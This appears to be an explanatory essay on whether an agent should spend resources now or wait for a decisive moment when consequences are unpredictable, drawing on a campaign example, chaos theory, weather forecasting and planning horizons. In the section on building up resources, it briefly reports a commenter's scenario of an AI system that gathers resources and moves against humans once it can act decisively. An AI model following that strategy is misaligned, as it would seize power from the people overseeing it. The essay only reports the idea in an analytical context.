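# Acting now or waiting for a decisive moment when consequences are hard to predict

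## The argument for holding back and the reply to it

When an agent has a distant goal, limited resources and little idea what its early actions will do, it can use some of its resources now or save them all for later. This choice comes up in election campaigns, philanthropy, research planning and war, and people who share a goal disagree about it. Some argue that the agent should hold everything back until it can see what its actions will achieve. Critics reply that the agent can tell better early actions from worse ones even with poor forecasts, and that waiting has its own drawbacks.

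People often put the first view as "save your powder", a figure of speech from gunpowder warfare, where a soldier who fires too early has nothing left when the enemy comes within range. The origin of its older form, "keep your powder dry", is doubtful. In *Quote or Proverb*, O'Toole (2011) found the words in a House of Lords debate of 28 February 1832, where the Earl of Radnor quoted a speaker who already credited them to Oliver Cromwell, dead for more than 170 years. The *Oxford English Dictionary* definition that O'Toole reproduces is about prudence and alertness, but *Keep your powder dry*, an entry on a website about the origins of phrases, gives the sense of saving resources until one needs them.

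### A campaigner with a fixed fund

Suppose that a campaigner wants a city to vote for a new tram line. The vote is five years away. She has £100,000, cannot raise more, and trails by 15,000 votes in the polls. In the last month she will be able to try out messages and see within days which ones work, and each £1,000 she spends then will close the gap by 200 votes. Money spent in the first year does more, because early impressions stick: each £1,000 moves the gap by 500 votes. But she cannot tell in which direction. A slogan that sounds persuasive today may remind voters of a tax they hate, and for all she knows it is as likely to widen the gap as to close it. (The figures are invented.)

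*Leverage* is how much each unit of resource spent at a given time changes the final outcome. Hers falls from 500 votes per £1,000 in the first year to 200 in the last month. A *decisive moment* is a time when an action's effect on the goal is both large and foreseeable, and here only the last month qualifies.

A *policy* is a rule for what to do in each situation the agent may meet. One example is "spend nothing for 59 months, then put everything behind the message that tests best"; another is "spend £20,000 a year on whatever looks good". The *horizon* of a plan is how far ahead the planner looks when choosing. A *short-horizon policy* is chosen by looking only a fixed, small number of steps ahead, as when the campaigner picks each step by its effect on next quarter's polls. The *predictability horizon* is the point beyond which forecasts do no better than the long-run average. In the first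 year, the vote is beyond the campaigner's predictability horizon.

### Five premises

The *waiting argument* has five premises, with T standing for the decisive moment:

1. Before T, no forecast ranks the available actions better than chance.
2. Resources not spent now keep their value.
3. At T the agent can recognise the moment and foresee its actions' effects.
4. What the agent has saved is enough to settle the outcome then.
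5. Nobody else settles the outcome first.

Therefore the agent should spend nothing before T.

The "available actions" in premise 1 have to include doing nothing. If every possible advertisement helped a little, buying some would be better than buying none, even if the campaigner couldn't rank them.

If she spends *x* thousand pounds in the first year, that money is equally likely to close the gap by 500*x* votes or widen it by 500*x*, so its expected effect is zero. The rest, spent in the last month, closes the gap by 200(100 − *x*) votes, so the expected total reduction is largest when *x* is 0. Higher early leverage would not change this result, because the possible gains and losses would still cancel.

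Spending early does affect her chance of winning, reducing it from certainty to 50%. If she holds everything back, she can close a gap of 20,000 votes, and the gap is only 15,000, so she wins. If she spends £10,000 early and it backfires, the gap grows to 20,000 and the remaining £90,000 closes only 18,000, so she loses.

The table changes one premise at a time and leaves the others as they were.

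| Premise dropped | Change to the case | Why "spend nothing before T" is now wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Records of earlier votes show which message works in the first year. | £30,000 closes the gap at once; waiting needs £75,000 for the same win. |
| 2 | Advertising prices treble before the last month. | The saved fund closes only about 6,700 votes. Booking last-month space today, and choosing the message later, closes 20,000. |
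| 3 | In the last month she still cannot tell good messages from bad. | A blind attempt to close the gap then costs £75,000; the same coin toss costs £30,000 in the first year. |
| 4 | She trails by 30,000 votes. | Waiting loses for certain. A blind £40,000 in the first year, with £60,000 kept for the end, wins half the time. |
| 5 | In year three a rival group uses the polls to get the question settled by law. | The saved fund buys nothing. A blind £30,000 in the first year had an even chance of closing the gap in time. |

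If any of premises 2 to 5 is false, holding everything back is a mistake, even though the campaigner knows no more than before about the effects of early spending.

Premise 1 affects her chance of winning only if the other four premises are in doubt. If those four were certain, she would win by waiting however good her early forecasts were, and a forecast could only save her money. But nobody is certain of all four. If each has an independent 90% chance of holding, the chance that all four hold is about 66%. Suppose also that a gap closed in the first year stays closed and that nothing later can overturn the result. Spending £30,000 without a forecast then wins 50% of the time, which is worse than waiting, while spending it according to a forecast that is right four times in five wins 80% of the time, which is better. So the more doubtful premises 2 to 5 are, the more the case for waiting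 depends on premise 1.

### The forecasting reply

The *forecasting reply* denies premise 1, holding that people can foresee the effects of early actions well enough to choose better actions over worse ones. Someone who makes this reply can still accept that money will keep its value, that the last month will be recognisable, that the fund is large enough and that there is no rival. Objections to those claims require no skill at forecasting what early actions do. Different evidence is relevant to each premise, such as forecasters' track records for premise 1, rates of return for premise 2 and the conduct of opponents for premise 5.

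Premise 1 is also a very strong claim, and writers who seem to hold it tend to defend a milder one. In *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman argue that many real systems become unpredictable at some finite horizon, past which even sophisticated agents predict no better than simple rules of thumb. They wanted to show that AI systems would have little advantage over people in long-range strategy, and they do not recommend waiting. A rule of thumb can still do better than chance. Replying to a comment by Vanessa Kosoy, Barak separated a predictable component of events, which a simple baseline captures well, from a chaotic component that amounts to noise over the long run. If he is right, our campaigner should distrust elaborate five-year schemes, but she may still have grounds for preferring one early action to another. Kosoy denied even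 the milder claim. She pointed out that wealth and technology have grown for long periods without settling into a fixed distribution, which leaves room for planning far ahead.

The philosopher Toby Ord made a similar case for delay in a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project. He calls the difficulty nearsightedness. Someone who spends a decade on making AI safer may learn afterwards that another risk mattered more, that a different part of the problem was critical, or that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done now has less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later. Even if work is worth only a tenth as much now, it is better to do it now when the chance of being able to do it later is below one in ten.

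Ignorance alone doesn't favour waiting either. The case for holding back needs a reason to expect that we will be able to predict consequences better later. Anthony DiGiovanni argues that our grasp of long-run consequences is too coarse for us to compare our options at all. This is close to what philosophers call *cluelessness*, which means having no grounds to say whether an action's total effects are better or worse than those of its alternative. If that were permanent, no moment would ever be decisive, so premise 3 would be false and the campaigner would have no more reason to keep her money than to spend it. The essay *The Learning Trap* simulates such agents. One falls back on the status quo when it cannot compare its options, while another with identical beliefs picks freely among them. Their shared beliefs give no reason to prefer the first agent's policy.

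### Waiting, idleness, study and saving up

Until the last month, a campaigner who is waiting behaves the same way as one who has given up. But only the one who is waiting has a rule for what to do at T, and she could say today what would make her spend.

Unspent money may also have effects of its own. Incumbents in American politics carry funds from one election to the next, and researchers have disagreed about whether these war chests scare off challengers. In *War Chests as Precautionary Savings*, Goodliffe built a model that deliberately leaves out deterrence, where an incumbent who faces a weak challenger saves money in case later races are harder. Goodliffe tested the model's predictions on House incumbents from 1982 to 1998. The incumbents in the model hold back money they don't need for the present race, whereas a campaigner who followed the waiting argument would hold back money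 she badly needs now.

Delaying a decision in order to study it is also different from spending nothing before T. Software developers have a maxim about deciding at "the last responsible moment", and Coding Horror's *The Last Responsible Moment* adds that putting off binding decisions does not mean stopping work. Suppose the campaigner spends £2,000 in year two on testing messages. She has broken the rule to spend nothing before T. The expense makes sense only if the trial can teach her which messages work early or what to do in the last month. In the first case, premise 1 stops being true once the results are in. In the second, she could not count on premise 3 without the trial.

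Building up resources departs further from the strict argument. Ord distinguishes direct work on a risk from building general-purpose resources such as money, political influence and supporters, which people can use for whatever final steps prove important. He suggests that an early hour spent recruiting people to a cause could well produce a hundred hours of work later. But anyone who hires a fundraiser is predicting that she will bring in more than she costs. So a person who builds up resources has already given up premise 1 for at least one kind of action and keeps it only for direct attempts to affect the outcome. A commenter on Barak and Edelman described an AI system that follows this version of the policy. The system can't predict which plan for taking power would succeed, so it gathers resources of every kind and moves against humans once it has enough to do so decisively. This strategy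 requires confidence that resources will be useful, but not a long-range plan.

Where an agent keeps its savings can also matter. In August 2026 a dispute broke out over the philosopher William MacAskill's case for saving money until an "intelligence explosion", a period of extremely rapid progress driven by AI. *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* objects that investing the savings in AI would, if anything, accelerate the problem the donors want to solve. In that case the savings would keep their market value but the task they are meant for would get harder, so premise 2 would fail in substance.

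### When delay can help

According to *Adding important nuances to “preserve option value” arguments*, a post about putting off irreversible actions to keep options open, delay can be better than acting now only if the later decision will be better informed or the later action will be more effective. If neither holds, the agent will face the same choice again, or a worse one, with no more knowledge. Even if one does hold, the gain from waiting must exceed the loss from shrinking benefits and missed opportunities.

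The campaigner's only reason to wait is to learn which message works. Waiting reduces her leverage from 500 votes to 200, so if she knew in the first year which message worked, she should spend at once. If the effect of early advertisements had faded within weeks, she would have had a second reason to wait, because late spending would have been more effective.

The post's author expects that later decisions will usually be better informed, though by widely varying amounts, and thinks that delay more often reduces an action's value than increases it. Donors have tended to be more hopeful about waiting. According to *The best reason to give later*, their current best guesses are likely to be several times more cost-effective than their past ones, which suggests that the guesses will keep improving. The economist Eva Vivalt prefers a fund that pays out in the future, partly because knowledge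 is growing and partly because the present is unlikely to be the best time to give. In an 80,000 Hours interview about patient philanthropy, Phil Trammell argues that the moment you happen to live in is probably not the most pivotal one, just as the needy person you happen to pass in the street is probably not the one who could make the best use of your money.

Some of this disagreement arises because the two sides are discussing different things. A briefing for ministers is of little use once they have voted, whereas money can go to the next opportunity. Trammell's analogy also has a gap, because a donor can compare people in need before sending money but cannot compare future moments in the same way. Premise 3 requires the agent to recognize a better moment when it arrives, and showing that one probably lies ahead does not establish that the agent will.

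## What it means for consequences to be unpredictable

The argument for waiting starts from the claim that nobody can foresee what early actions will do. That could be true for several reasons, not all of which favour waiting. People can reduce some uncertainty by starting to study the question today. Other uncertainty shrinks only as the decisive moment approaches, and that kind gives the tram campaigner a reason to hold on to her money.

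### Four sources of unpredictability

Some systems are so sensitive to their starting conditions that a tiny measurement error soon ruins a forecast. Mathematicians call this *chaos*, and it can arise even in a system whose laws involve no chance. Better measurement helps a little, but most of the uncertainty goes away only as the date being forecast gets closer.

*Random shocks* are events that nobody could have predicted from the available information, such as a burst water main that floods the tram route a week before the vote. The campaigner can study past campaigns to learn how often shocks happen and how big they tend to be, but she has to wait to find out which ones will happen in this campaign.

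She may also not know how the system works, such as whether voters care more about fares or traffic. A survey might settle that in the first month, but if nobody looks into it, she may know no more in year five than she does now.

Finally, consequences are hard to predict because other people react. A rival group reads her leaflets and answers them, and publishing a forecast can change the outcome it predicts. *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (AI Impacts, 2023) suggests treating markets as "anti-inductive", because people have an incentive to look for patterns and respond to them. If traders notice that a share rises every Friday, they buy it on Thursday, and the Friday rise disappears. Studying opponents helps much less when they are also studying you than when their habits are fixed. As the vote approaches, this uncertainty shrinks only to the extent that others run out of time to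 respond.

These sources can also compound one another. In *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence*, Valadão, Aurell and colleagues (2026) point out that the random jostling of molecules affects both very small disturbances in a fluid and how well anyone can predict the large-scale flow. Chaos magnifies these molecular shocks, so some error would grow even if the instruments were perfect.

### The predictability horizon of a chaotic system

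Suppose that a forecaster's measurement of today's conditions is wrong by a small amount *e*. In a chaotic system the error grows in proportion to its own size, so after a time *t* it has become

*e* × exp(*Lt*),

where *L* is the rate of growth, known as the Lyapunov exponent. The forecast is useless once the error reaches some size *D*, such as the typical difference between two days picked at random. Setting *e* × exp(*Lt*) equal to *D*, dividing by *e* and taking logarithms gives the predictability horizon:

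*t* = ln(*D*/*e*) / *L*.

The measurement error sits inside a logarithm, which makes precision a poor way to buy time. Say that errors double every day, so that *L* is ln 2, or about 0.69 per day, and that a temperature forecast is useless once it is wrong by 6.4 degrees. (These figures are invented.)

| Error in today's measurement | *D*/*e* | Predictability horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 degrees | 64 | 6 days |
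| 0.0001 degrees | 64,000 | 16 days |
| 0.0000001 degrees | 64,000,000 | 26 days |

Each thousandfold improvement in measurement accuracy extends the forecast horizon by ln(1000)/*L*, or about ten days, however good the instruments already were. To forecast 100 days ahead, the forecaster would need to measure today's temperature to within about 5 × 10⁻³⁰ degrees. If she waits until six days before the date, an ordinary thermometer is accurate enough. A system in which errors grew half as fast would have twice the horizon, but better instruments can't change the growth rate.

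Even this is too optimistic for air and water. Valadão and colleagues explain that the formula holds only while both *e* and *D* are very small, because a turbulent fluid contains eddies of many sizes and the small ones change much faster than the large ones. They estimate that for a wind of 10 metres per second, the formula applies only to errors below about 6 centimetres per second, far smaller than the errors weather forecasters work with.

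The meteorologist Edward Lorenz saw that this could lead to a harder limit on prediction. He proposed that in some fluids, two almost identical states become as different as two random ones within a fixed time, however small the initial difference. According to *Quantum Reality, Complex Numbers and the Meteorological Butterfly Effect*, he described this limit in a 1969 paper on how uncertainty spreads from small scales to large ones, not in his better-known 1963 paper on chaos.

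A rough calculation shows how this can happen. An eddy's lifetime is proportional to its width to the power 2/3, so an eddy half as wide lasts 63% as long. If the largest eddies last a day and an error takes about one eddy lifetime to spread to each larger size, then an error that starts in even the smallest eddies needs at most 1 + 0.63 + 0.63² + … days to spread through the largest, which adds up to 1/(1 − 0.63), or 2.7 days. Instruments that could track eddies a thousandth as wide as the largest would let a forecaster predict nearly that far ahead, and perfect instruments would add less than an hour.

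*Power law error growth in multi-hierarchical chaotic systems* (2019) states that the horizon is strictly finite if the growth rate rises fast enough as errors get smaller. For instance, if an error of size *e* grows at the rate *a*/*e*ᵇ, with *a* and *b* positive, it takes (*D*ᵇ − *e*ᵇ)/(*ab*) to reach size *D*. This time never exceeds *D*ᵇ/(*ab*), however small *e* is.

### The two-week limit on weather forecasts

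The familiar two-week limit on weather forecasts is older than Lorenz's 1969 paper. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025), Vonich and Hakim trace it to a 1966 report by Charney and colleagues, who found that errors in an early computer model of the atmosphere doubled every five days. At that rate, an error grows about sevenfold in two weeks. By the simple formula, measurements a thousand times better would extend the forecast by fifty days. If Lorenz was right about small scales, most of that gain would be impossible.

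Later estimates are a little higher. Vonich and Hakim cite a study that estimated that cutting today's measurement errors tenfold would extend useful forecasts outside the tropics to about 15 days. In other experiments, researchers ran a detailed model twice from almost the same starting conditions, and the runs took 17 days to diverge fully in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics. Averaging many forecasts smooths out random errors and gives some skill up to about 23 days.

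One experiment used GraphCast, a neural network trained on decades of past data to predict weather. For 732 starting times in 2020, researchers used the weather that followed to adjust the starting conditions until GraphCast reproduced that weather as closely as possible. This cut the error at ten days by 86% on average. In a smaller set of runs with longer tuning, forecasts stayed useful by a common standard for 27.5 days and kept some detectable skill for 33 days.

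No one can yet use this to forecast a month ahead, because Vonich and Hakim tuned the starting conditions using the weather that actually followed. They describe the result as proof that starting conditions good enough for such a forecast exist, but there is no method yet for finding them in time to make one. Some of the tuning also compensated for faults in GraphCast itself. When they gave the same starting conditions to a different network, Pangu-Weather, the error at four days fell by only 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast.

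In a follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) adjusted the network and left the starting conditions alone. Forecasts improved about as much as they had when the starting conditions were adjusted. Any mixture of the two corrections worked about equally well, so they couldn't tell from a better fit whether they had corrected the measurements or the model. They made more progress by also testing changes to the starting conditions on a second network, Pangu-Weather, and accepting only those that improved both networks' forecasts. The gap between the two networks' average improvements then fell from 64% to 10%. A planner whose forecasts keep failing may likewise not know whether the cause is chaos, which she can do little about, or a mistaken theory, which she could correct.

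There is also some doubt about what these networks can reveal about nature. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* that the networks lack the rapid growth of very small errors that physics-based models show. They traced this to training data that leave out small, fast motions. The networks learn the average effect of those motions without the errors that come with them, so they predict large-scale weather better. The version of Pangu-Weather that moves forward a day at a time gives useful forecasts for 9.3 days. In the version that moves an hour at a time, the growth of small errors is closer to what is expected, and forecasts are useful for only 2.0 days.

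Vonich and Hakim suspect that small-scale errors may matter less in the real atmosphere than the classical theory supposes. Hassanzadeh and colleagues show that the networks would look insensitive to small errors even if the real atmosphere were sensitive to them, though they add that a network isn't necessarily wrong because its results differ from those of a physics-based model. The true limit of predictability remains unresolved. Without hindsight, forecasters are still far from being able to reliably predict the weather on a particular day next month.

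### Paths and distributions

We can predict that July in London will be warmer than January, even though we can't predict whether it will rain on a given afternoon next July. The *path* is the exact sequence of events, and the *distribution* is the range of possible events and their probabilities. A forecaster can't predict the path past the predictability horizon, but she may still know a good deal about the distribution.

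Climate science depends on predicting the statistics of the weather without predicting individual events. For example, a climate scientist can expect more heatwaves in 2060 without knowing when each will happen. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (Beucler, Neelin and colleagues, 2026) describes climate projection as estimating how these statistics change when greenhouse gases, airborne particles or land use change, rather than as extending a weather forecast to longer times.

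Distributions can be hard to predict too, though for different reasons. Many of the conditions that climate scientists care about have never occurred, so there are no records of them. Beucler and colleagues therefore say that researchers must be able to vary each outside influence in an AI climate model separately, and must test the model on conditions unlike those in its training data. The campaigner has a similar problem with her records of earlier votes. If the campaigns that spent most on television also had the most popular causes, she can't tell from the records what television does by itself, but she could find out with a trial.

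AI Impacts argues that parts of the brain are chaotic over periods of less than a second, which would make it impossible to simulate exactly what a given person will do. People still predict each other fairly well, partly because some behaviour doesn't depend on the chaotic parts and the rest can have stable statistics. AI Impacts adds that those statistics could themselves shift chaotically, which would make even the odds unpredictable, but it makes no strong claim about how often this happens.

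### Outcomes and differences between actions

Premise 1 is a claim about ranking actions. To rank two actions, the campaigner needs to predict the difference between their results, without having to predict either result itself.

Suppose a campaigner can send out one of two leaflets. One would gain 500 votes and the other 200, but the economy, scandals and the weather on polling day could easily move the result by 20,000 votes in either direction. She can't predict who will win, but she can still choose the right leaflet, because those other forces are the same whichever she sends. If the results are *a* + *S* and *b* + *S*, where *a* and *b* are the votes each leaflet gains and *S* is everything she can't predict, then the difference between them is *a* − *b*, which doesn't depend on *S*.

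Because of chaos, her choice can also change *S*. A different leaflet leads different people to stop and talk to each other, and after long enough the two histories may have little in common. The results are then *a* + *S*₁ and *b* + *S*₂. If *S*₁ and *S*₂ are independent and each follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20,000 votes, the better leaflet produces the better result only 50.4% of the time. But as long as both have the same average, the expected difference is still 300 votes, so she has no reason to choose differently, even though it will be nearly impossible to see afterwards that she chose well.

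So premise 1 requires both that the world be unpredictable and that the campaigner be unable to say whether *a* is larger than *b*. Since doing nothing is one of her options, she must also be unable to say whether a leaflet is better than no leaflet. She couldn't tell in the first year because she didn't know how voters would respond to a slogan. She didn't understand how the system works, or possibly how rivals would react, but she might reduce that ignorance by study long before the last month.

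Shocks and chaos can support premise 1 when an action's effect depends on later events. A slogan about investing in the future might gain 500 votes in a boom and lose 500 in a recession. If nobody can forecast the economy five years ahead, nobody can predict the slogan's effect, and she has a reason to wait until she knows. But this supports premise 1 only if the gains and losses balance on average. If recessions come in 30% of years, the slogan gains an average of 200 votes, which makes it better than silence. A defender of premise 1 could answer that unforeseen side effects are larger than any of these gains or losses, which is the worry behind cluelessness.

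A predictable outcome doesn't help her rank actions either. If nine in ten voters in a city already want the tram, she knows which side will win but may still have no idea which leaflet is better.

### Skilled forecasters and simple rules

In a 2022 essay about AI, Barak and Edelman claimed that skilled forecasters start out well ahead of simple rules but eventually do no better as they forecast further into the future. They pointed to forecasts of the weather and of the whole economy. They also cited Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasters, whose advice is to skip questions that are too easy or hopeless and work on the ones in between. Their graph of the claim was a cartoon rather than a fit to data, and they noted that they weren't using "chaotic" in its full technical sense.

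AI systems have since become able to do much longer tasks. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a task's length by how long it would take a skilled person. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the task length at which a leading model succeeds half the time is 16 hours or more, up from a few minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023. But a system can complete a long task by checking its work as it goes, without predicting far ahead, so these results don't settle whether anyone can forecast events years away.

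Barak and Edelman also offered indirect evidence from Swedish army entrance tests, on which doctors, lawyers and economists had scored higher than chief executives, mayors and members of parliament, whose jobs involve longer-range decisions. AI Impacts replied that the scores would look the same if leaders also needed charisma and employers had to trade it off against what the tests measure. That seems right, and the scores don't measure how well any of these people predicted anything.

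Kosoy objected to the mathematics. The standard result in chaos theory is about systems whose states stay within bounds. Such a system tends to settle into the same long-run distribution wherever it starts, so knowing its starting point eventually stops helping a forecaster predict its state. Her counterexamples, wealth and technology, are not yet near any bound that matters.

Her point affects whether the results of early actions last. Suppose an action adds 100 to some quantity. If half of any disturbance fades each year, about 3 of the 100 are left after five years. If the quantity instead grows by 3% a year and nothing pulls it back to a norm, the 100 grows to 116 in the same time. Random fluctuations may make the total impossible to forecast in both cases, but in the second the action still makes a difference that someone could have expected. Kosoy also argued that fast and slow processes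 are linked, so a planner can start with the slow ones and work back to what to do this week.

Barak answered that a simple baseline captures the predictable part of events. Such a baseline can include growth, since a forecaster can predict that it will continue at its usual rate. He added that noise generally affects complicated rules more, and referred to theorems about rules that turn a list of yes-or-no facts into a yes-or-no answer. For example, a forecaster might misread each fact 10% of the time. If her rule depends on a single fact, its answers have a correlation of 0.8 with the answers she would get from the true facts. If it depends on whether an even number of ten facts are true, so that one mistake reverses the answer, the correlation falls to 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11.

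But a rule can use many facts without being so fragile. If the forecaster goes by the majority of a very long list, the correlation is about 0.59. The theorems count against plans in which every detail has to go right, but they don't rule out skilled judgements that weigh a lot of evidence. Kosoy was unconvinced too, and told Barak that his claim seemed suspect unless he could make it more rigorous. The weather networks partly support both positions. In Hassanzadeh and colleagues' experiments, leaving out fine detail improved the forecasts, as Barak might expect, but the networks are nothing like a simple rule of thumb.

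Another commenter thought the essay had misidentified what declines as forecasts reach further ahead. Good rules of thumb are hard to find and hard to use well, so forecasting as well as possible may take more skill at longer distances. But the benefit of having slightly more skill than someone else eventually declines, and AI Impacts makes the same correction. In the temperature example, a forecaster with an error of 0.1 degrees has a horizon of 6 days, while a rival with instruments a thousand times better has a horizon of 16 days. Both can forecast tomorrow well and can only guess a month ahead, so the rival's advantage is largest in between. Barak and Edelman could accept most of this, since Tetlock's advice already favors the middle range. It is still unclear how far ahead that range lies for a question like the tram vote, where nobody has measured how fast errors grow.

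## When looking only a short way ahead is the best policy

An agent who cannot forecast far into the future may still plan well, because much of what happens later doesn't affect what the agent should do first. Mathematicians have worked out conditions under which a short-horizon policy does as well as or better than a longer-sighted one. But a short horizon is not in itself a reason to wait, since a planner who ignores the distant future will often spend everything at once.

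### States, actions and rewards

A *Markov decision process* is the standard mathematical description of an agent that makes a series of choices. At each step the agent is in some *state*, such as "£60,000 left, 12,000 votes behind, 30 months to go". It takes an *action*, such as buying posters, receives a *reward*, which is a number that measures how good that step was, and moves to a new state. The probability of each new state depends only on the present state and the action, so the state has to include everything about the past that affects the future.

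Rewards arrive at different times, so the agent needs a way to add them up. A *discount factor* *g*, between 0 and 1, makes a reward one step away count *g* times as much as the same reward now, and a reward two steps away *g*² times as much. The agent tries to maximise the expected value of

*r*₀ + *g* *r*₁ + *g*² *r*₂ + …

where *r*₀ is the reward now, *r*₁ the reward at the next step, and so on. A discount factor of 0.9 may express impatience, but it can also stand for a 10% chance at each step that the whole enterprise comes to an end.

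### How much lies beyond the horizon

Suppose that no step pays less than 0 or more than *R*. The most that an agent can collect after its first *H* steps is then

*g*ᴴ*R* + *g*ᴴ⁺¹*R* + *g*ᴴ⁺²*R* + … = *g*ᴴ*R* / (1 − *g*).

An agent who follows the best plan for *H* steps, as if nothing came afterwards, gets at least that plan's total over those steps. No agent can get more than that total plus the amount above, so ignoring everything after *H* steps lowers the agent's total by at most *g*ᴴ*R*/(1 − *g*).

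A market stall can earn up to £100 a week, but each week there is a 10% chance that the council closes the market for good. Here *g* is 0.9, and the stall's expected total earnings are at most £1,000. A stallholder who plans ten weeks ahead loses at most £349 of this by ignoring later weeks. Planning 20 weeks ahead reduces the maximum loss to £122, and planning 44 weeks ahead reduces it to less than £10, or 1% of the £1,000. If the weekly chance of closure were only 1%, she would have to plan 459 weeks ahead, almost nine years, to limit the loss to 1%.

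Nobody can improve much on this bound without knowing more about the problem. *Reinforcement Learning with Multi-Step Transition Predictions* (2026) proves that for every number of steps *K* an agent can predict, there is a problem in which it loses an amount proportional to *g*ᴷ/(1 − *g*), even with perfect predictions. In the proof, the agent must choose between two branches, and information about which is better arrives just after its predictions run out.

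The bound doesn't help the tram campaigner. Her only reward comes with the vote in month 60, so a plan that stops in month 12 leaves it out.

### When later events cannot change the first step

An agent needs only the first step of its plan today, and it can sometimes work out that step by looking a limited way ahead. *How long is long enough?* (2024), a paper on scheduling batteries and other energy stores, defines a planning window as a *forecast horizon* if its decisions for the first day remain optimal whatever the prices are after the window ends. Any longer window is then also a forecast horizon.

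A forecast horizon is how far ahead an agent needs to see, while the predictability horizon is how far ahead it can see. If the agent can see as far as it needs to, it isn't harmed by being unable to predict what happens after that.

The truncation bound gives one case where looking only a short way ahead is best. Suppose the stallholder compares two first moves by the best total each can lead to within *H* weeks. Later weeks can add at most *g*ᴴ*R*/(1 − *g*) to either total, so if one move leads by more than that, they cannot change which move is better. With a 10% weekly chance of closure, a lead of £50 at 29 weeks is enough, because later earnings are worth at most £47 in total.

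Bean and Smith (1984) proved a more general result in *Conditions for the Existence of Planning Horizons*. They considered discounted problems that go on for ever, with a finite number of options at each decision and costs that eventually stay below some exponential curve. Every such problem has a finite version whose first decision agrees with an optimal policy for the endless one. The result doesn't give the required length, and if two policies are equally good, the recommended first step may keep switching as the planner lengthens the window. Bean and Smith showed that if the best policy eventually repeats in a cycle, such ties disappear for almost all interest rates, so a planning horizon exists.

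Bes and Sethi (1988) studied problems that involve chance in *Concepts of Forecast and Decision Horizons*. They treated these horizons as conditional, which let them bring together what earlier writers had called "strong" and "weak" horizons. With a strong horizon, the first decision is right whatever happens later, while with a weak one it is right only if later events are restricted in some way, for example if advertising prices never treble. A planner who relies on a weak horizon has therefore made a forecast about the distant future, though perhaps a very modest one.

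Physical limits can also make later demand irrelevant to current decisions. According to *Further Results on Planning Horizons in the Production Smoothing Problem*, the length of a factory's planning horizon depends critically on bottlenecks, such as an empty or full warehouse. If the warehouse will be empty on 1 March under any sensible plan, nothing the factory makes in January can meet demand in April, so the manager can ignore April when planning January. These horizons are often short. Federgruen and Tzur (1994) reported in *Minimal forecast horizons and a new planning procedure* that the minimum forecast horizon tends to cover only a few orders for firms that weigh the fixed cost of placing an order against the cost of storage.

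Savings have the opposite effect to a bottleneck, because each pound the campaigner keeps this month can be spent in the month of the vote. Unless money does more good now than any later use could, her best first step depends on what a pound will do at the end, so no window that stops before the vote is a forecast horizon.

### Planning again after every step

In *receding-horizon control*, an agent plans *H* steps ahead, carries out only the first step, checks where it is, and plans *H* steps again. Businesses do the same with production schedules and call it rolling-horizon planning. *A theory of rolling horizon decision making* (1991) attributes much of the method's usefulness to the cost of forecasting. An agent that has to pay for information about the future has good reason to buy only what it needs for the next few decisions.

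If rewards are never negative, replanning doesn't weaken the truncation bound. The agent still loses at most *g*ᴴ*R*/(1 − *g*), because each new window includes one more step, and an extra step cannot make the best available plan worse. But each new schedule may differ markedly from the last, on which other people have already based their plans. Federgruen and Tzur call this practical drawback nervousness.

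It also matters whether the agent can undo its first step. A driver who replans at every junction can recover from a wrong turn. The campaigner can drop a slogan that isn't working, but she can't get the fund back once she has spent it.

### Why a poor model calls for a shorter horizon

So far the agent has known the rules of its world, and looking further ahead could only help or make no difference. If the agent has to learn the rules from limited data, looking further ahead can make its choices worse.

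Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, explained this by analogy with *overfitting*, where a statistician fits a complicated curve to a few points and captures the noise. They distinguished the discount factor in the agent's real goal (*G*) from the one it plans with (*g*). A lower *g* makes the agent more short-sighted, and by a common rule of thumb, its planning horizon is 1/(1 − *g*) steps.

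If *g* is 0, the agent takes whatever action gives the highest immediate reward, so mistaken beliefs about where actions lead don't affect its choice. As *g* rises, more policies could be optimal, depending on what the agent believes about the consequences. A world with ten states and two actions has 1,024 policies. If no two actions tie for the highest immediate reward, only one of these policies can be optimal when *g* is 0. When *g* is close enough to 1, at least 256 can be, as long as some states offer less than the highest reward. With more candidates, a bad policy is more likely to look best because of a fluke in the data.

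Jiang and colleagues turned this into a bound. With probability at least 1 − *δ*, the loss from planning with a learned model is no more than

(*G* − *g*)*R* / ((1 − *G*)(1 − *g*)) + (2*R* / (1 − *g*)²) × √(ln(2*SAP*/*δ*) / 2*n*).

Here *S* and *A* are the numbers of states and actions, *P* is the number of policies that could be optimal at *g*, and *n* is how many times the agent has seen each action tried in each state. The first term is the loss from short-sightedness, which falls to zero as *g* approaches *G*. The second is the loss from a poor model, which rises with *g* and falls with more data. Raising *g* from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies 1/(1 − *g*)² by 100, and because *n* is under a square root, the agent would need at least 10,000 times as much data to compensate. This worst-case guarantee is loose. For datasets as small as those in the experiments, it is close to or above the largest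 possible loss, so it mainly shows the direction of the effects.

In the experiments, the researchers generated 1,000 random worlds with ten states and two actions, and set *G* at 0.99. The planner learned each world from 5 to 50 records of random behaviour, each ten steps long. It then made plans with different values of *g*, and the researchers scored every plan in the true world by the true goal. Plans made with very low or very high values of *g* scored badly. The best value rose with the amount of data in almost every world, but its average stayed below about 0.65. By the rule of thumb, that is a horizon of less than three steps, compared with 100 steps for the true goal.

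They found a similar pattern when the planner had an accurate simulator but too little time to use it fully. In RockSample, a test problem with very many possible situations, the planner simulated 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 possible futures before each move. It always earned the most by planning to an intermediate depth, and the best depth increased with the number of futures. In the random worlds, too, the best value of *g* varied with the amount of data. The planner came close to the best result by holding back part of its data, planning from the rest with several values of *g*, and keeping the value that did best on the held-back part. The campaigner could do something similar with her records of earlier votes, if she had enough of them.

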